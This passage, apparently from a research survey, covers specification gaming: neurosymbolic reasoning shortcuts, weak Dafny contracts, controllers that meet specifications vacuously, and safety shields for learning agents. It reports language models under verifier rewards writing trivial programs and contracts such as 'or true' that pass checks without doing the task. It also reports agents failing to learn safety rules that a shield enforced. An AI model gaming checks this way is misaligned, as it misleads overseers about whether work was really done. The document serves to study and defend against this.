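| NeurASP, general formula | 41.0% | 41.1% | 99.5% |
| Takemura and Inoue's method | 41.1% | 68.3% | 99.5% |
| Semantic Loss | 19.1% | 19.1% | 27.1% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

About 41% of these test images are zeros and ones, so a network that reads those correctly and gets every 2, 3 and 4 wrong scores about 41%. Both wrong readings in the earlier table do this. The two versions of NeurASP, which connects a network to a logic solver, apply the same arithmetic, but one lists the digit pairs that give each sum and the other states the sum as a formula. The added sum helped only the version with the list, so removing an ambiguity from the rules doesn't guarantee that training will correct the wrong reading.

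Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks, which softens logic into degrees of truth, differ in that they had not learned the training sums. They scored 19.1%, but a network that reads each image separately and gets all four sums right must read 0 and 1 correctly, so it scores at least 41%. A reasoning shortcut in the strict sense therefore doesn't explain their scores.

Takemura and Inoue also report that DeepProbLog and DeepStochLog stayed below 2%. Their figures for DeepStochLog on five increasingly complete versions of the task are 0.4, 0.4, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0. If these are fractions rather than percentages, they closely match NeurASP's results with the general formula, which are 41.0%, 41.1%, 91.5%, 99.4% and 99.5%. It seems likely that the units were mixed up, in which case DeepStochLog would be among the systems that recovered once they had enough sums.

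In the same comparison, the rules given for Takemura and Inoue's own method accept only the intended pair for each sum, such as 2 followed by 3 for 5, while those for the other systems accept several pairs with the right total. Such strict rules would leave no ambiguity even with four sums, yet the method scored 41.1% with four, so it is hard to tell how much of its later improvement came from the added sums.

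### Why wrong concepts matter

A reasoning shortcut doesn't break the rule or lower accuracy on data like the training data. Marconato and colleagues write in their 2026 overview that shortcuts are not an issue for developers who need only accurate labels that comply with the rules. Shortcuts matter when someone relies on the concepts themselves.

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues gave the example of a self-driving car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. Its network may learn to report a red light whenever either is present, and the car will still always obey the rule. If engineers move the same network into an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

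The wrong concepts also mislead anyone who asks why the car stopped, since the explanation will mention a red light that isn't there. A formal proof that the car always stops for pedestrians has the same weakness if it relies on the network's concept of "pedestrian". Developers can't find the fault by measuring the accuracy of the car's decisions. They have to compare the network's concepts with ones that people have checked, or test the network under rules that treat pedestrians and red lights differently.

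### Counting the possible readings

Four things determine whether a task permits shortcuts: its rules, the combinations of concepts in its training data, what the training rewards, and how freely the network can map images to concepts. Marconato and colleagues combined them in a formula for the number of readings that fit perfectly:

$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\,\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \text{ for every } g \text{ in the training data}\,\bigr].$$

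Here $g$ is a true combination of concepts, such as the pair (2, 3), and $\beta$ is the rule that turns concepts into a label. Each $\alpha$ is one way of reading the concepts, correctly or not, and $\mathcal{A}$ contains all the readings the network could learn. The formula counts the readings that give the right label on every training combination. The correct reading is always one of them, so any count above 1 means that shortcuts exist.

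In the restricted addition task, a network that reads one image at a time can map each of the digits 0 to 4 to any of those five digits, which gives $5^5 = 3{,}125$ possible mappings. Three of them produce the right sums. A network that reads each pair of images as a whole can assign it any ordered pair of digits with the right sum. It has 1 option for the sum 0, 2 for the sum 1, 4 for the sum 5 and 3 for the sum 6, so $1 \times 2 \times 4 \times 3 = 24$ mappings produce the right sums.

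The formula assumes that each image determines its concepts and that each combination of concepts determines one label. It counts only readings that treat the same concepts the same way every time. Mixtures of two passing readings can also fit the labels, and there can be infinitely many such mixtures. Some networks can't represent them. For example, a network that predicts each digit independently can't mix "2 and 3" with "3 and 2", because it would sometimes answer "2 and 2" and get the sum wrong.

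A network can learn the wrong concepts even when its training data include every combination of them. Suppose a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and go if there is neither. To obey the rule, a network that classifies the whole scene at once must label the scene with neither correctly, but it can label each of the other three scenes as any of the three stopping combinations. So 27 ways of labeling the scenes satisfy the rule, and 26 of them are wrong.

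Another example has three yes/no concepts, and the label records whether the number of yeses is odd or even. The network can map each of the eight combinations to any of the four with the same label and still get the label right, which gives $4^8 = 65{,}536$ passing readings. If the network has to predict each concept separately, only four remain, the correct one and three that swap yes and no for two of the concepts. If it also has to use the same procedure for all three concepts, only the correct reading remains.

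Marconato and colleagues tested this on the three-concept task and on digit addition with every combination of digits present. For each system and task, they trained networks until 30 fitted the labels almost perfectly, then checked how many of those had learned a shortcut. On the three-concept task, all of them had. On digit addition, 96.7% had with DeepProbLog, 82.9% with Semantic Loss and 100% with Logic Tensor Networks. None learned a shortcut on either task when the networks had to read each concept separately.

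The formula can also help explain how accurate trained networks become. In another task, Takemura and Inoue gave their systems only the remainder of a sum after division by some number $k$. If $k$ is 9, the digits 0 and 9 are interchangeable, and a network that reads both as the same digit gets about 90% of digits right. DeepProbLog scored 89.5% with 25,600 training examples. If $k$ is 7, three pairs of digits are interchangeable, and a network that merges each pair gets about 70% right. DeepProbLog scored 71.3%.

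The results for $k = 10$ don't fit so well. Only two readings satisfy the rule there, the correct one and one that adds 5 to every digit and drops any tens. A network that picked between them at random would average about 50% over many runs, but no system scored above 17.8%.

### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is adding rules that exclude the wrong readings, as the sum 0+2=2 does. Developers can also train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts. If the network had to predict products as well as sums, both shortcuts in the restricted addition task would fail, because reading 2 and 4 as 3 and 3 gives the product 9 instead of 8, and reading 2 and 3 as 4 and 1 gives 4 instead of 6.

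Marconato and colleagues tried this on a small set of digit pairs and scored the concepts with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and false identifications. In all three systems, networks that learned only sums scored 0. Those that learned only products scored between 38 and 78, and those that learned both scored at least 98. The remedy needs a second set of labels, and many applications have no suitable second task. Experts may also be unable to tighten a rule without excluding the correct concepts.

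Reading each concept separately worked perfectly with complete data, but it isn't enough when the training data omit some combinations. In the task with four sums, for example, the two wrong readings already treat each image separately. Separate reading is also harder to arrange outside digit tasks. Each digit comes in its own image, but a pedestrian and a traffic light can appear in the same photograph, so a network detecting one can also use pixels from the other.

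Another option is to require the network to redraw the image from its concepts and a record of the handwriting style. The network then can't read two different digits as the same one. This would rule out both shortcuts with the four sums, because one reads 2 and 4 both as 3 and the other reads 1 and 3 both as 1. The requirement doesn't rule out a reading that swaps digits one for one, and learning to redraw complicated images is difficult.

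Developers can also reward the network for using all concepts equally often, although this is counterproductive when some concepts really are rare. Another remedy is to label the concepts in some of the images. Marconato and colleagues compared these remedies on an addition task with only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, chosen so that a network can swap the meanings of even and odd digits and still get every sum right. All the networks read each image separately. The table gives their F1 scores for concepts.

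| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Redrawing the image | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Using concepts equally often | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Labelling some concepts | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
| Equal use and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy solved the problem in any system, and even all three together left Semantic Loss below 50. Semantic Loss scored above 99 for the sums in every row, so its developers would not have seen the problem in the labels. Marconato and colleagues concluded that no general recipe exists. Their 2026 overview still lists designing effective remedies that don't require extensive labelling as an open problem.

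They are also sceptical of the method that Li and colleagues proposed for the missing sixes. They think it spreads probability over all the concepts that satisfy the rules, including the unintended ones, so it doesn't address reasoning shortcuts directly.

In theory, labelling every concept in a complete set of training data leaves only the correct reading. In practice it is expensive and can slightly lower accuracy on the final task. Marconato and colleagues tested this labelling on real driving scenes with 21 concepts and four possible actions, using DeepProbLog because it guarantees that the actions comply with the rules. Labelling the concepts raised the system's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 and lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2.

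The labels can also be wrong. In the driving data, annotators marked the concepts that permit a left turn as absent in many scenes where the car could turn left. The networks trained on those labels learned to report the concepts as absent every time.

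## Programs and proofs that pass the checker without doing the job

A program verifier proves that a program meets a formal specification on every input it could receive. The proof covers only the specification, which may not capture what its author wanted. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the specification is a contract. Its preconditions state what the program may assume about its input, and its postconditions state what must be true of its output.

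Suppose the shop's owner wants a program that sorts refund claims by date, and writes a postcondition requiring that the dates in the output never decrease. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list meets this contract, because an empty list has no claims out of order. The verifier therefore accepts it. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sorting example. Its Dafny test set includes 182 programs that all pass the verifier, even though somebody deliberately altered either the contract or the plain-English requirement for each one so that the two no longer match.

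### Controllers that break their own assumptions

In reactive synthesis, an algorithm builds a program directly from its specification. Engineers use it for controllers that must keep responding to their environment. Few controllers can cope with every possible environment, so the specification usually requires the system to meet its guarantees only if the environment behaves as assumed.

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare a program that meets its specification by making the specification's assumptions fail to a coach who promises a team's owners a win, provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

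Their technical example is a controller that receives requests ($r$) and issues grants ($g$):

$$\bigl(\mathsf{GF}\,r \,\wedge\, \mathsf{G}(r \to \mathsf{X}(\neg r \,\mathsf{W}\, g))\bigr) \;\to\; \mathsf{G}(r \to \mathsf{X}\,g).$$

Here $\mathsf{G}$ means "always", $\mathsf{F}$ means "eventually", $\mathsf{X}$ means "at the next step", and $\neg r\,\mathsf{W}\,g$ means that no request comes before a grant. The formula requires the controller to grant every request at the next step, assuming that requests keep coming forever and that nobody repeats a request before a grant.

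A controller that never grants anything satisfies this formula. If the environment repeats its first request, it breaks the assumption about repeats. If it makes no further requests, or never makes one, it breaks the assumption that requests keep coming. The "if" part is false in every case, so the controller meets its specification vacuously. Unlike a network that denies a broken lamp is broken, this controller makes the condition false in the world.

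The synthesis algorithm has no preference for this controller over a useful one. It treats the environment as an adversary and looks for any controller that makes the formula true. Bloem and colleagues argue that a desirable system should meet four goals, and that standard synthesis meets only the first:

- **Be correct.** Fulfil the guarantees if the environment fulfils the assumptions.
- **Don't be lazy.** Fulfil the guarantees as well as possible, in as many situations as possible, even when the assumptions fail. An air traffic controller built for fewer than 100 planes shouldn't stop serving all of them when one too many arrives.
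- **Never give up.** If no strategy can secure the guarantees against every environment, still try to fulfil them when the environment allows it.
- **Cooperate.** Where possible, allow or help the environment to fulfil the assumptions.

One response is to score outcomes instead of only classing them as acceptable or unacceptable. The table lists the scores Bloem and colleagues use to illustrate this, though only the order of the scores matters.

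| Assumptions | Guarantees | Standard synthesis | Synthesis that rewards delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Met | 1 | 2 |
| Hold | Broken | 0 | 0 |
| Broken | Met | 1 | 2 |
| Broken | Broken | 1 | 1 |

In the request example, the new scores remove the incentive to ignore requests, because a controller that grants each one immediately scores 2 in every run. They don't help in the coach example, because the coach can't be sure of winning. Playing fairly risks a 0, while injuring a player guarantees at least a 1, so an algorithm that maximises the worst possible score still injures the player. Cooperation therefore has to be a separate goal.

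Another response changes how the algorithm interprets "if". In a widely used form of synthesis, the controller must keep its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. Under this rule, a controller that ignores the first request fails at the next step, because an environment that is still waiting has not yet broken any safety assumption. But if the guarantee is only that a grant will come eventually, it is not a safety property, and the controller can again ignore every request.

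Engineers can also test the assumptions before building anything. One way is to swap the roles and check whether the environment could satisfy its assumptions whatever the controller did. In the request example it could not, which reveals the problem. Bloem and colleagues call this condition rather strong, so it will also reject some reasonable specifications.

Ehlers and Raman (2014), in *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis*, describe a simpler test, which removes an assumption and checks whether a controller can still meet the guarantees. If it can, the assumption is unnecessary, which often points to a badly written guarantee. Both assumptions in the request example are unnecessary, since a controller can grant every request at the next step whatever the environment does, and deleting them also closes the loophole. The test would not flag the coach's assumption, because injuries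 really do make winning harder. Ehlers and Raman's tool reports unnecessary assumptions automatically, but they note that it can't detect an engineer's misunderstanding of what the system is for.

### A verifier as the reward

A synthesis algorithm finds loopholes by searching through controllers, and training a language model on a verifier's results can have a similar effect. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) trained a model with 7 billion parameters to write Dafny programs for given contracts. The model received the full reward if its program passed the verifier and a smaller one if the program compiled but did not verify. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581.

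Tan then read the programs that the training run had logged for five held-out problems. Early in training, the programs became very short and were already close to the final version. Two flaws in the contracts explained most of this.

One contract, for a problem about packing cowbells into boxes, had a trivial postcondition, requiring only that the result be at least zero. The model's program returned 0 for every input, and the verifier correctly accepted it.

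The other flaw was a leaked answer. The contract for a problem about the area of a farm defined a helper function that computed $ab - a - b + 1$, then required the result to equal the function's value. The model's program just called the function. This program always gives the right answer, so it would satisfy someone who needed the farm's area. It defeats only the purpose of the training, which was to teach the model to work out solutions. A trivial postcondition is worse because it lets wrong programs pass.

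The model had not tampered with the verifier. Tan's checks rejected programs that rewrote the contract or added "assume false", a statement that lets Dafny prove anything. Such checks can stop a model from changing or bypassing a contract but can't detect that the contract is too weak. Training probably made the model more likely to write short programs because they earned rewards. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the model had worked out what the problems were meant to teach.

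The contracts came from a collection whose creators had found similar problems. According to Amster and colleagues, the creators read specifications by hand and judged about a tenth too weak and a further sixth badly translated from the original task. In response, Tan had Claude Opus 4.5 score each problem for difficulty, for how faithfully the contract matched the task, and for how much of the answer the contract gave away. Tan kept the problems that scored well enough, which reduced the full collection from 2,334 problems to 1,149.

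The same kind of training then did much worse, with held-out reward rising from 0.003 to 0.247 and falling back to 0.097 by the end. Closing loopholes probably explains part of the difference, but the filter had also removed easy problems, and the new set included problems from seven sources that the original had not used. Tan's five logged problems show how the model exploited weak contracts, but not how much of the original 0.581 came from those exploits.

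Tan gives another reason for the slower learning. The training method compares several attempts at the same problem, so it learns little from a problem on which all of them succeed or all of them fail. If each of $K$ attempts succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of a useful mixture is

$$1 - p^K - (1-p)^K.$$

With eight attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 15% for a problem that the model solves one time in fifty, and under 3% for one that it solves one time in 300. Better contracts make each reward more meaningful but also rarer, so developers have some reason to tolerate weak contracts.

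Tan recovered part of the loss by giving a larger, 30-billion-parameter model up to four attempts and showing it the verifier's error messages between them. After training, its programs passed the verifier on 31.1% of held-out problems, up from 5.4%. Nearly all of its successes came on the first attempt. Over half of the logged training runs that failed on the first attempt ended in empty or nearly empty programs.

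### When the model writes the contract

A model can satisfy a verifier even more easily if it also writes the specification. In *Re:Form*, Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) gave models finished Dafny code and rewarded them for adding contracts that the verifier could prove. Some of the resulting postconditions were trivial, such as requiring that −1.111 equal −1.111. Others ended in "or true", which makes any condition hold.

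Weak contracts can look more reasonable. One program searches a grid for a princess, marked "p", and returns her position. The reference contract requires the returned cell to contain a "p". The model trained on the verifier's verdicts wrote a contract that required only that each coordinate lie between −1 and the edge of the grid. The code meets this requirement, but so would a program that always returned the top left corner.

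Yan and colleagues then added a reward for contracts at least as strong as a reference contract that another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had written. The comparison has two parts, both of which the Dafny verifier can check:

$$\text{pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow \text{pre}_{\text{new}}, \qquad \text{pre}_{\text{ref}} \Rightarrow (\text{post}_{\text{new}} \Rightarrow \text{post}_{\text{ref}}).$$

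The new contract must accept every input that the reference contract accepts, and for those inputs its postcondition must imply the reference's. An impossible postcondition such as 1 = 2 would pass the second check, because a false statement implies anything. But the verifier would then reject the code unless the precondition admitted no inputs, which the first check rules out as long as the reference accepts some.

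For each model, the table gives the share of outputs that the verifier accepted and the share whose contracts were at least as strong as the reference.

| Model size (parameters) | Before reinforcement learning | Rewarded for passing the verifier | Also rewarded for matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 33.6% / 18.0% | 92.8% / 20.7% | 65.8% / 30.1% |
| 3 billion | 48.0% / 26.6% | 85.2% / 30.7% | 75.0% / 44.7% |
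| 14 billion | 62.9% / 34.2% | 92.6% / 37.3% | 85.9% / 55.3% |

For the largest model, rewarding only the verifier's verdict raised acceptance by 30 points but strength by just 3. The share of outputs that passed without matching the reference grew from 29% to 55%. Adding the comparison with the reference to the reward brought that share back to 31% but lowered acceptance by 7 points. These shares somewhat overstate the number of weak contracts, because the verifier can fail to prove an implication that holds.

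The reference itself may be weak, and somebody has to supply it. That can be done in training or in a benchmark, but an owner who already had a correct contract for a new program wouldn't need a model to write the contract.

A contract that looks strong can still have a gap. For the princess problem, Yan and colleagues describe a contract from the model trained with the comparison as strictly stronger than the reference. It requires that no princess exist if both coordinates are −1, and that the returned cell contain her if neither is. As printed, it doesn't cover an answer such as (−1, 3), where only one coordinate is −1, so that answer meets the contract but would violate the reference.

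### Tests as a weaker checker

Most developers check programs with tests, which run the program on selected inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Suppose a function is meant to add up the refunds on an order, and its only test uses refunds of $60 and $30. A function that always returns 90 passes. A verifier would reject it if the contract required the sum, because the verifier checks every possible order.

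Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-PROOF*, measured how much tests miss. They wrote formal specifications for 500 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug reports from open-source Python projects, and used them to evaluate Claude Opus 4.8. About a quarter of its patches that passed every hidden test were still wrong for some input. Giving the model a structured specification in plain English did not solve this.

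A counterexample shows that a patch is wrong but not why. The model could not see the hidden tests, so many of these patches were probably incomplete fixes rather than attempts to satisfy the tests. The benchmark is public, though, and Ma and colleagues warn that models may have memorised parts of such benchmarks. One way to isolate gaming is to give a model tests that contradict the task description, because a program that follows the description will fail them.

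When the model was given a correct formal specification, the share of problems it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it wrote its own specification first, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of its specifications passed an audit. Most of those that failed constrained only part of the required behaviour, as the princess contract does.

Specifications from unresolved problems also failed the audit more often than those from resolved ones, at 92% compared with 51%. These rates must be based on a different count from the 56% pass rate, because both are higher than the 44% overall failure rate it implies.

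### Translating the specification back into English

Checking whether a specification matches its purpose requires something to compare it with, and usually the only thing available is the request in ordinary language. The obvious method is to show a language model both texts and ask whether they agree. Amster and colleagues suspected that a model which has just read "sort a list" will tend to find sorting in the specification. Their tool, claimcheck, therefore works in two steps:

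1. One model reads the formal specification, without the original request, and describes in plain English what it guarantees.
2. A second model compares this description with the request, without seeing the formal specification, and reports any mismatch.

In one case, the request was to remove the front element of an array. The contract had the right form but the wrong range, and the first model, which had not seen the request, described it as keeping everything except the last element. The second model detected the mismatch with the request. When Amster and colleagues gave the first model the request, the tool caught 6.0 to 8.8 percentage points fewer of the defects.

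The tool was tested on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications in four formal languages. Its score is the average of the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of defective ones it flagged. It scored between 87.9 and 93.1, compared with 79.6 to 84.0 for a single model given both the request and the specification. That model's scores rose to between 83.0 and 88.9 when it was also given the tool's list of harmless rewrites and typical errors.

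Most of the tool's remaining advantage came from accepting more of the faithful specifications. In Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, it flagged 88.4% of the defective specifications, while the single model with the list flagged 95.9%. An owner mainly worried about weak specifications might prefer the single model for Lean.

The benefit also depends on the models. When Gemini 3.7 Flash was the judge, a single call scored above 91, and a variant of the two-step method came within a point of the single call with the list. Amster and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison on model-written Lean statements, where translating back did worse than judging directly. The defects in their own test were often easy to catch. In Isabelle, another proof language, 92% of the defective statements were the opposite of the correct statement.

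### Replacing the goal

Translating a theorem can fail to reveal a flaw in it, because an accurate translation preserves the flaw. For example, the statement "if a whole number is greater than 5 and less than 3, it is prime" has a valid proof because no number meets both conditions. The contradiction is obvious here but can be very hard to see when the conditions involve advanced mathematics.

A vacuity check looks for this flaw in the proof instead of the wording. *Beyond LLM Judge* (Mei and Douglas, 2026) describes one for Lean. It replaces the theorem's conclusion with an opaque statement, a placeholder about which nothing is known, and runs the proof again. A proof that relied on the real conclusion should now fail. If it still succeeds, it never used the conclusion, most likely because the conditions contradict each other. In the example, the proof shows that no number is both above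 5 and below 3, so it would prove the placeholder as well as it proves "is prime".

Mei and Douglas developed the check after a real case. They were using AI agents to translate the NIST Digital Library of Mathematical Functions, a reference work, into Lean. One entry concerns the zeros of the Fresnel integral $C(z)$, a function of a complex number $z = x + iy$. It lists the zeros with positive $x$ and $y$ in order of increasing absolute value and describes where they lie far along the list.

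The Lean version listed the same zeros in order of increasing $x$ and required the list to include all of them, which is impossible. Zeros further along the list come closer and closer to the real axis, so their $y$ becomes tiny. The function is also symmetric, so whenever $x + iy$ is a zero, $y + ix$ is one too. Some zeros therefore have arbitrarily small $x$, so no zero can come first.

An agent proved the theorem, but it holds only vacuously because its assumptions are contradictory. The translation check judged the statement faithful, as did every other method that Mei and Douglas compared. A review of the proof first revealed the contradiction. The vacuity check now catches it, but this case inspired the check, so the result is weak evidence of how well the check works on new cases.

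The check needs a finished proof, and it tests that proof rather than the theorem's conditions. If the conditions contradict each other but the proof doesn't use the contradiction, replacing the conclusion breaks the proof and the theorem passes the check. A simpler part of the check flags theorems that Lean can prove with its most basic steps, but many such theorems are legitimate. Across three outside collections of Lean statements, which mostly lacked the proofs that the main check needs, the check flagged 39 statements as vacuous, 21 of them wrongly.

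Mei and Douglas combine the vacuity check with two others. Language models compare the Lean statement with the original, both directly and after translation into English, and a program evaluates formulas at sample points. A statement is accepted only if it fails none of the checks. The table compares this combination with a single judgement by GPT-5.5.

| Collection | Wrong statements among those accepted: all checks | Same: GPT-5.5 | "Correct" statements flagged: all checks | Same: GPT-5.5 |
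|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei and Douglas's own | 4.8% | 15.7% | 45.1% | 17.6% |
| Beyond Compilation | 1.9% | 4.4% | 38.4% | 11.4% |
| ProofNet | 9.2% | 14.8% | 14.7% | 8.0% |

The combined checks let through fewer wrong statements but also flagged far more statements labelled correct. Many of these labels were wrong. When experts reviewed the flagged statements in Beyond Compilation, a collection of graduate-level mathematics, they found that only 35 of the more than 90 flags on statements labelled correct were false alarms.

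Over 40 of the "correct" statements in that collection had faults in the original mathematics. One was a bound on how far certain partial sums can be from 1. Its Lean version was a faithful translation, and every language model accepted it, but the numerical check showed that the function $e^z$ breaks the bound. Comparing a specification with its source can't find this kind of error, because the two agree.

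### Attacking the specification

A specification that is too weak will accept some wrong program, so a developer can test it by trying to find one. Ma and colleagues did this when they built their 500 specifications. They first confirmed that the verifier accepted a correct program and rejected the original buggy one. Then they made small changes to the correct program, one at a time, and required the verifier to reject most of the changed programs.

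The refund-sorting contract would do badly on such a test. If a small change made the program skip a claim, the verifier would still accept the program, because the remaining claims would be in date order. The developer would then know to add a postcondition requiring the output to contain exactly the same claims as the input.

Small changes can't reveal every gap, so Ma and colleagues also had several language models act as auditors and attack each specification. Some tried to write a wrong program that the verifier would accept, which would show that the specification was too weak. Others looked for inputs on which the specification disagreed with the repaired code, which would show that it was too strong or wrong. The verifier or the code settled disputes, so an auditor's claim alone was not enough to reject a specification. Surviving these attacks doesn't prove that a specification is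 complete, since the auditors may miss a gap that a model later finds during training.

This approach can also work during training, when a model rewarded for verified code may learn to weaken the specification. Amster and colleagues describe a 2025 system, AlphaVerus, that tries to write a trivial program satisfying each specification to prevent this. Such a step would have caught Tan's cowbell contract, because a program that returns 0 satisfies it. It would help less with the farm contract, whose shortest solution is also correct.

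The agent that wrote specifications for Ma and colleagues could see the correct patch and the tests. Most developers lack that help, and an agent given only a bug report has to infer the intended behaviour. Ma and colleagues state that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an intention expressed in ordinary language.

In Mei and Douglas's project, auditor agents read records of problems that other agents left unresolved, fix simple mistakes such as a wrong convention, and pass harder questions to a person. A corrected statement has to go through all the checks again. If a statement fails a check, for example because the source contains a misprint, only a human expert can approve it. With this division of labour, the project formalised about 1,000 entries, roughly a tenth of the reference work, in two person-months.

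## Agents with limited actions

A proof checker evaluates finished work, but an agent acts one step at a time, so its enforcer has to evaluate each action before anyone knows what will follow. An action that looks harmless can leave the agent in a position where every remaining option is bad. Shields deal with this by using a model of the agent's environment to predict what each action could lead to.

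### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain shielding using the example of a hot water tank. An agent opens and closes the valve that lets water in and learns by trial and error to use little energy.

1. An engineer writes a model of the tank. It holds 100 litres, loses between 0 and 1 litre per second, and gains between 1 and 2 while the valve is open. The model leaves out the heater, which has no bearing on whether the tank overflows.
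2. The engineer writes a safety formula. The level must stay above 0 and below 100 litres, and after each change the valve must keep its setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.
3. An algorithm works out which actions are safe. It treats the problem as a game in which the tank may make any move the model allows, and finds the set $W$ of situations from which the controller can keep the formula true for ever. An action is safe if every situation it might lead to belongs to $W$.
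4. At each step, the shield masks all the actions that are unsafe in the current situation.
5. The agent picks one of the others, observes how much energy it used, and adjusts its behaviour.

In symbols, the agent in situation $s$ may choose from

$$\text{safe}(s) = \{\, a : s' \in W \text{ for every } s' \text{ that the model allows after } a \,\}.$$

The finished shield won't open the valve when the level is above 93 litres. An open valve must stay open for three seconds and can add 2 litres per second, so the level can reach at most 99 litres from 93, but could reach 100 from 94. The shield also keeps the valve open until the level has risen to 4 litres, because the tank can lose 3 litres after the valve closes and before the valve may open again.

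A shield can also act after the agent has chosen, letting safe choices through and replacing unsafe ones with a safe action. This works even if the agent finished training before the shield existed.

### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that if the environment always behaves as the model allows, no run ever breaks the formula, whatever the agent has learned. The shield always leaves the agent at least one action, and it blocks an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation.

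Suppose the valve wears out and lets in 3 litres per second. The shield still allows the agent to open it at 93 litres, and the tank overflows three seconds later. In the published construction, the shield then stops restricting the agent altogether. The construction counts the game as won once the tank does something the model rules out, so it treats every action after that as safe. The proof shows only that the formula holds if the model holds, which is trivially true when the model is false. An engineer using this design would want a separate alarm for observations that contradict the model.

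Even with a perfect model, the shield guarantees only that the agent satisfies the formula. If a nearly empty tank costs least to heat, the agent has a reason to keep the level near the bottom. Anyone who then ran a bath would get mostly cold water, and the shield would allow this because the formula doesn't require hot water. The agent's reward pushes it towards behaviour that satisfies the formula but defeats its purpose, just as the customer's complaint pushes the shop's assistant towards split refunds.

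Many environments involve chance, and a shield that blocked every action with any risk might block nearly everything. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a tool that uses a threshold instead. The risk of an action is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes it and then acts as safely as possible:

$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; m(s'),$$

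where $m(s')$ is the lowest probability of trouble that any later behaviour can achieve from $s'$. The shield permits actions whose risk is at or below the threshold. If none qualifies, it permits the least risky one, however dangerous that is.

One of their example settings looks 15 steps ahead and permits a risk of up to 5%. The limit applies to each decision, not to the whole job, so the total risk can be much higher. If an agent takes a 5% risk twenty times, and each danger passes before the next decision, the chance of at least one accident is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 64%.

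The tool computes the risks automatically, but Pranger and Könighofer note that somebody still has to write the model. The user must also supply a function that translates what the agent observes into a state of the model. If that function returns the wrong tank level, the shield looks up the safe actions for the wrong state.

### Taking the shield away

An agent may learn little about a rule that something else enforces. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake in which a snake that crashes loses. Some agents trained without a shield and lost 100 points for each defeat. Others trained behind a shield that blocked risky turns, so they hardly ever crashed and never learned the penalty for crashing. A third group also lost 100 points for each action that the shield blocked.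 The table gives the number of wins in 1,000 games for the agents rewarded for reckless play.

| Training | Wins with the shield removed | Wins with the shield on |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield, no feedback | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked actions | 776 | 919 |
| Lenient shield, penalty for blocked actions | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents performed about equally well. Without it, the agent trained behind a shield with no feedback won 172 fewer games than the agent that never had a shield. Könighofer and colleagues concluded that agents trained this way had failed to learn the safety rule. Penalizing blocked actions helped only partly. The researchers suggest that the danger is harder to learn this way because the penalty comes when a crash is only possible, several moves before it would happen.

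*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) tested three simulated agents that had to reach their goals among four obstacles without colliding. Without the safety filter, agents trained with one common learning method collided in 98.3% of episodes, and agents trained with a more cautious method collided in 8.0%. With 16 agents in the same space, however, both kinds collided in every episode.

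The paper's remedy is to train the agents to imitate a controller with the filter attached. This eliminated collisions in the training setting and cut them to between 2% and 13% of episodes with 16 agents. Giving more weight to the reward for reaching the goal raised the success rate from 93.2% to as much as 97.9%, but also increased collisions in the crowded setting. The agents can therefore learn the rule by copying safe behaviour, at least for situations like those in training.

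Training with a safety filter is less risky if the filter is never removed. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that an agent can train without any knowledge of the filter and still learn the best policy that safety allows, provided the filter prevents all violations, restricts the agent no more than that requires, and stays on after training. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents that trained with a shield outperformed agents that got it only after training, whose habits could conflict with it. Larger penalties for unsafe behaviour made unshielded agents safer but didn't guarantee safety.

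The proof assumes that the filter correctly identifies what is safe. If a formula omits a case its author cared about, the agent is in much the same position as the Snake player after its shield is removed. It has learned to do well within the limits but has had no reason to learn why they exist. This is an extrapolation, since none of these experiments removed only part of a rule.

### Tool calls and written policies

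Unlike the Snake players, language-model agents can read the rule. A company can give the model its policy in plain English and also add a gate that checks each tool call before it runs. Two studies from 2026 measured what the gate adds, using τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy, with tools that change a database.

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) examines the benchmark's airline tasks. The tools carry out any well-formed request, even one the airline's policy forbids, so an agent can cancel a non-refundable booking and report success. In 78% of gpt-4o-mini's failures, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. Reddy and colleagues tested this small 2024 model and added four gates, short programs that read the database and reject calls that break a rule. One allows a cancellation only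 if the booking qualifies, and another blocks changes to the number of passengers.

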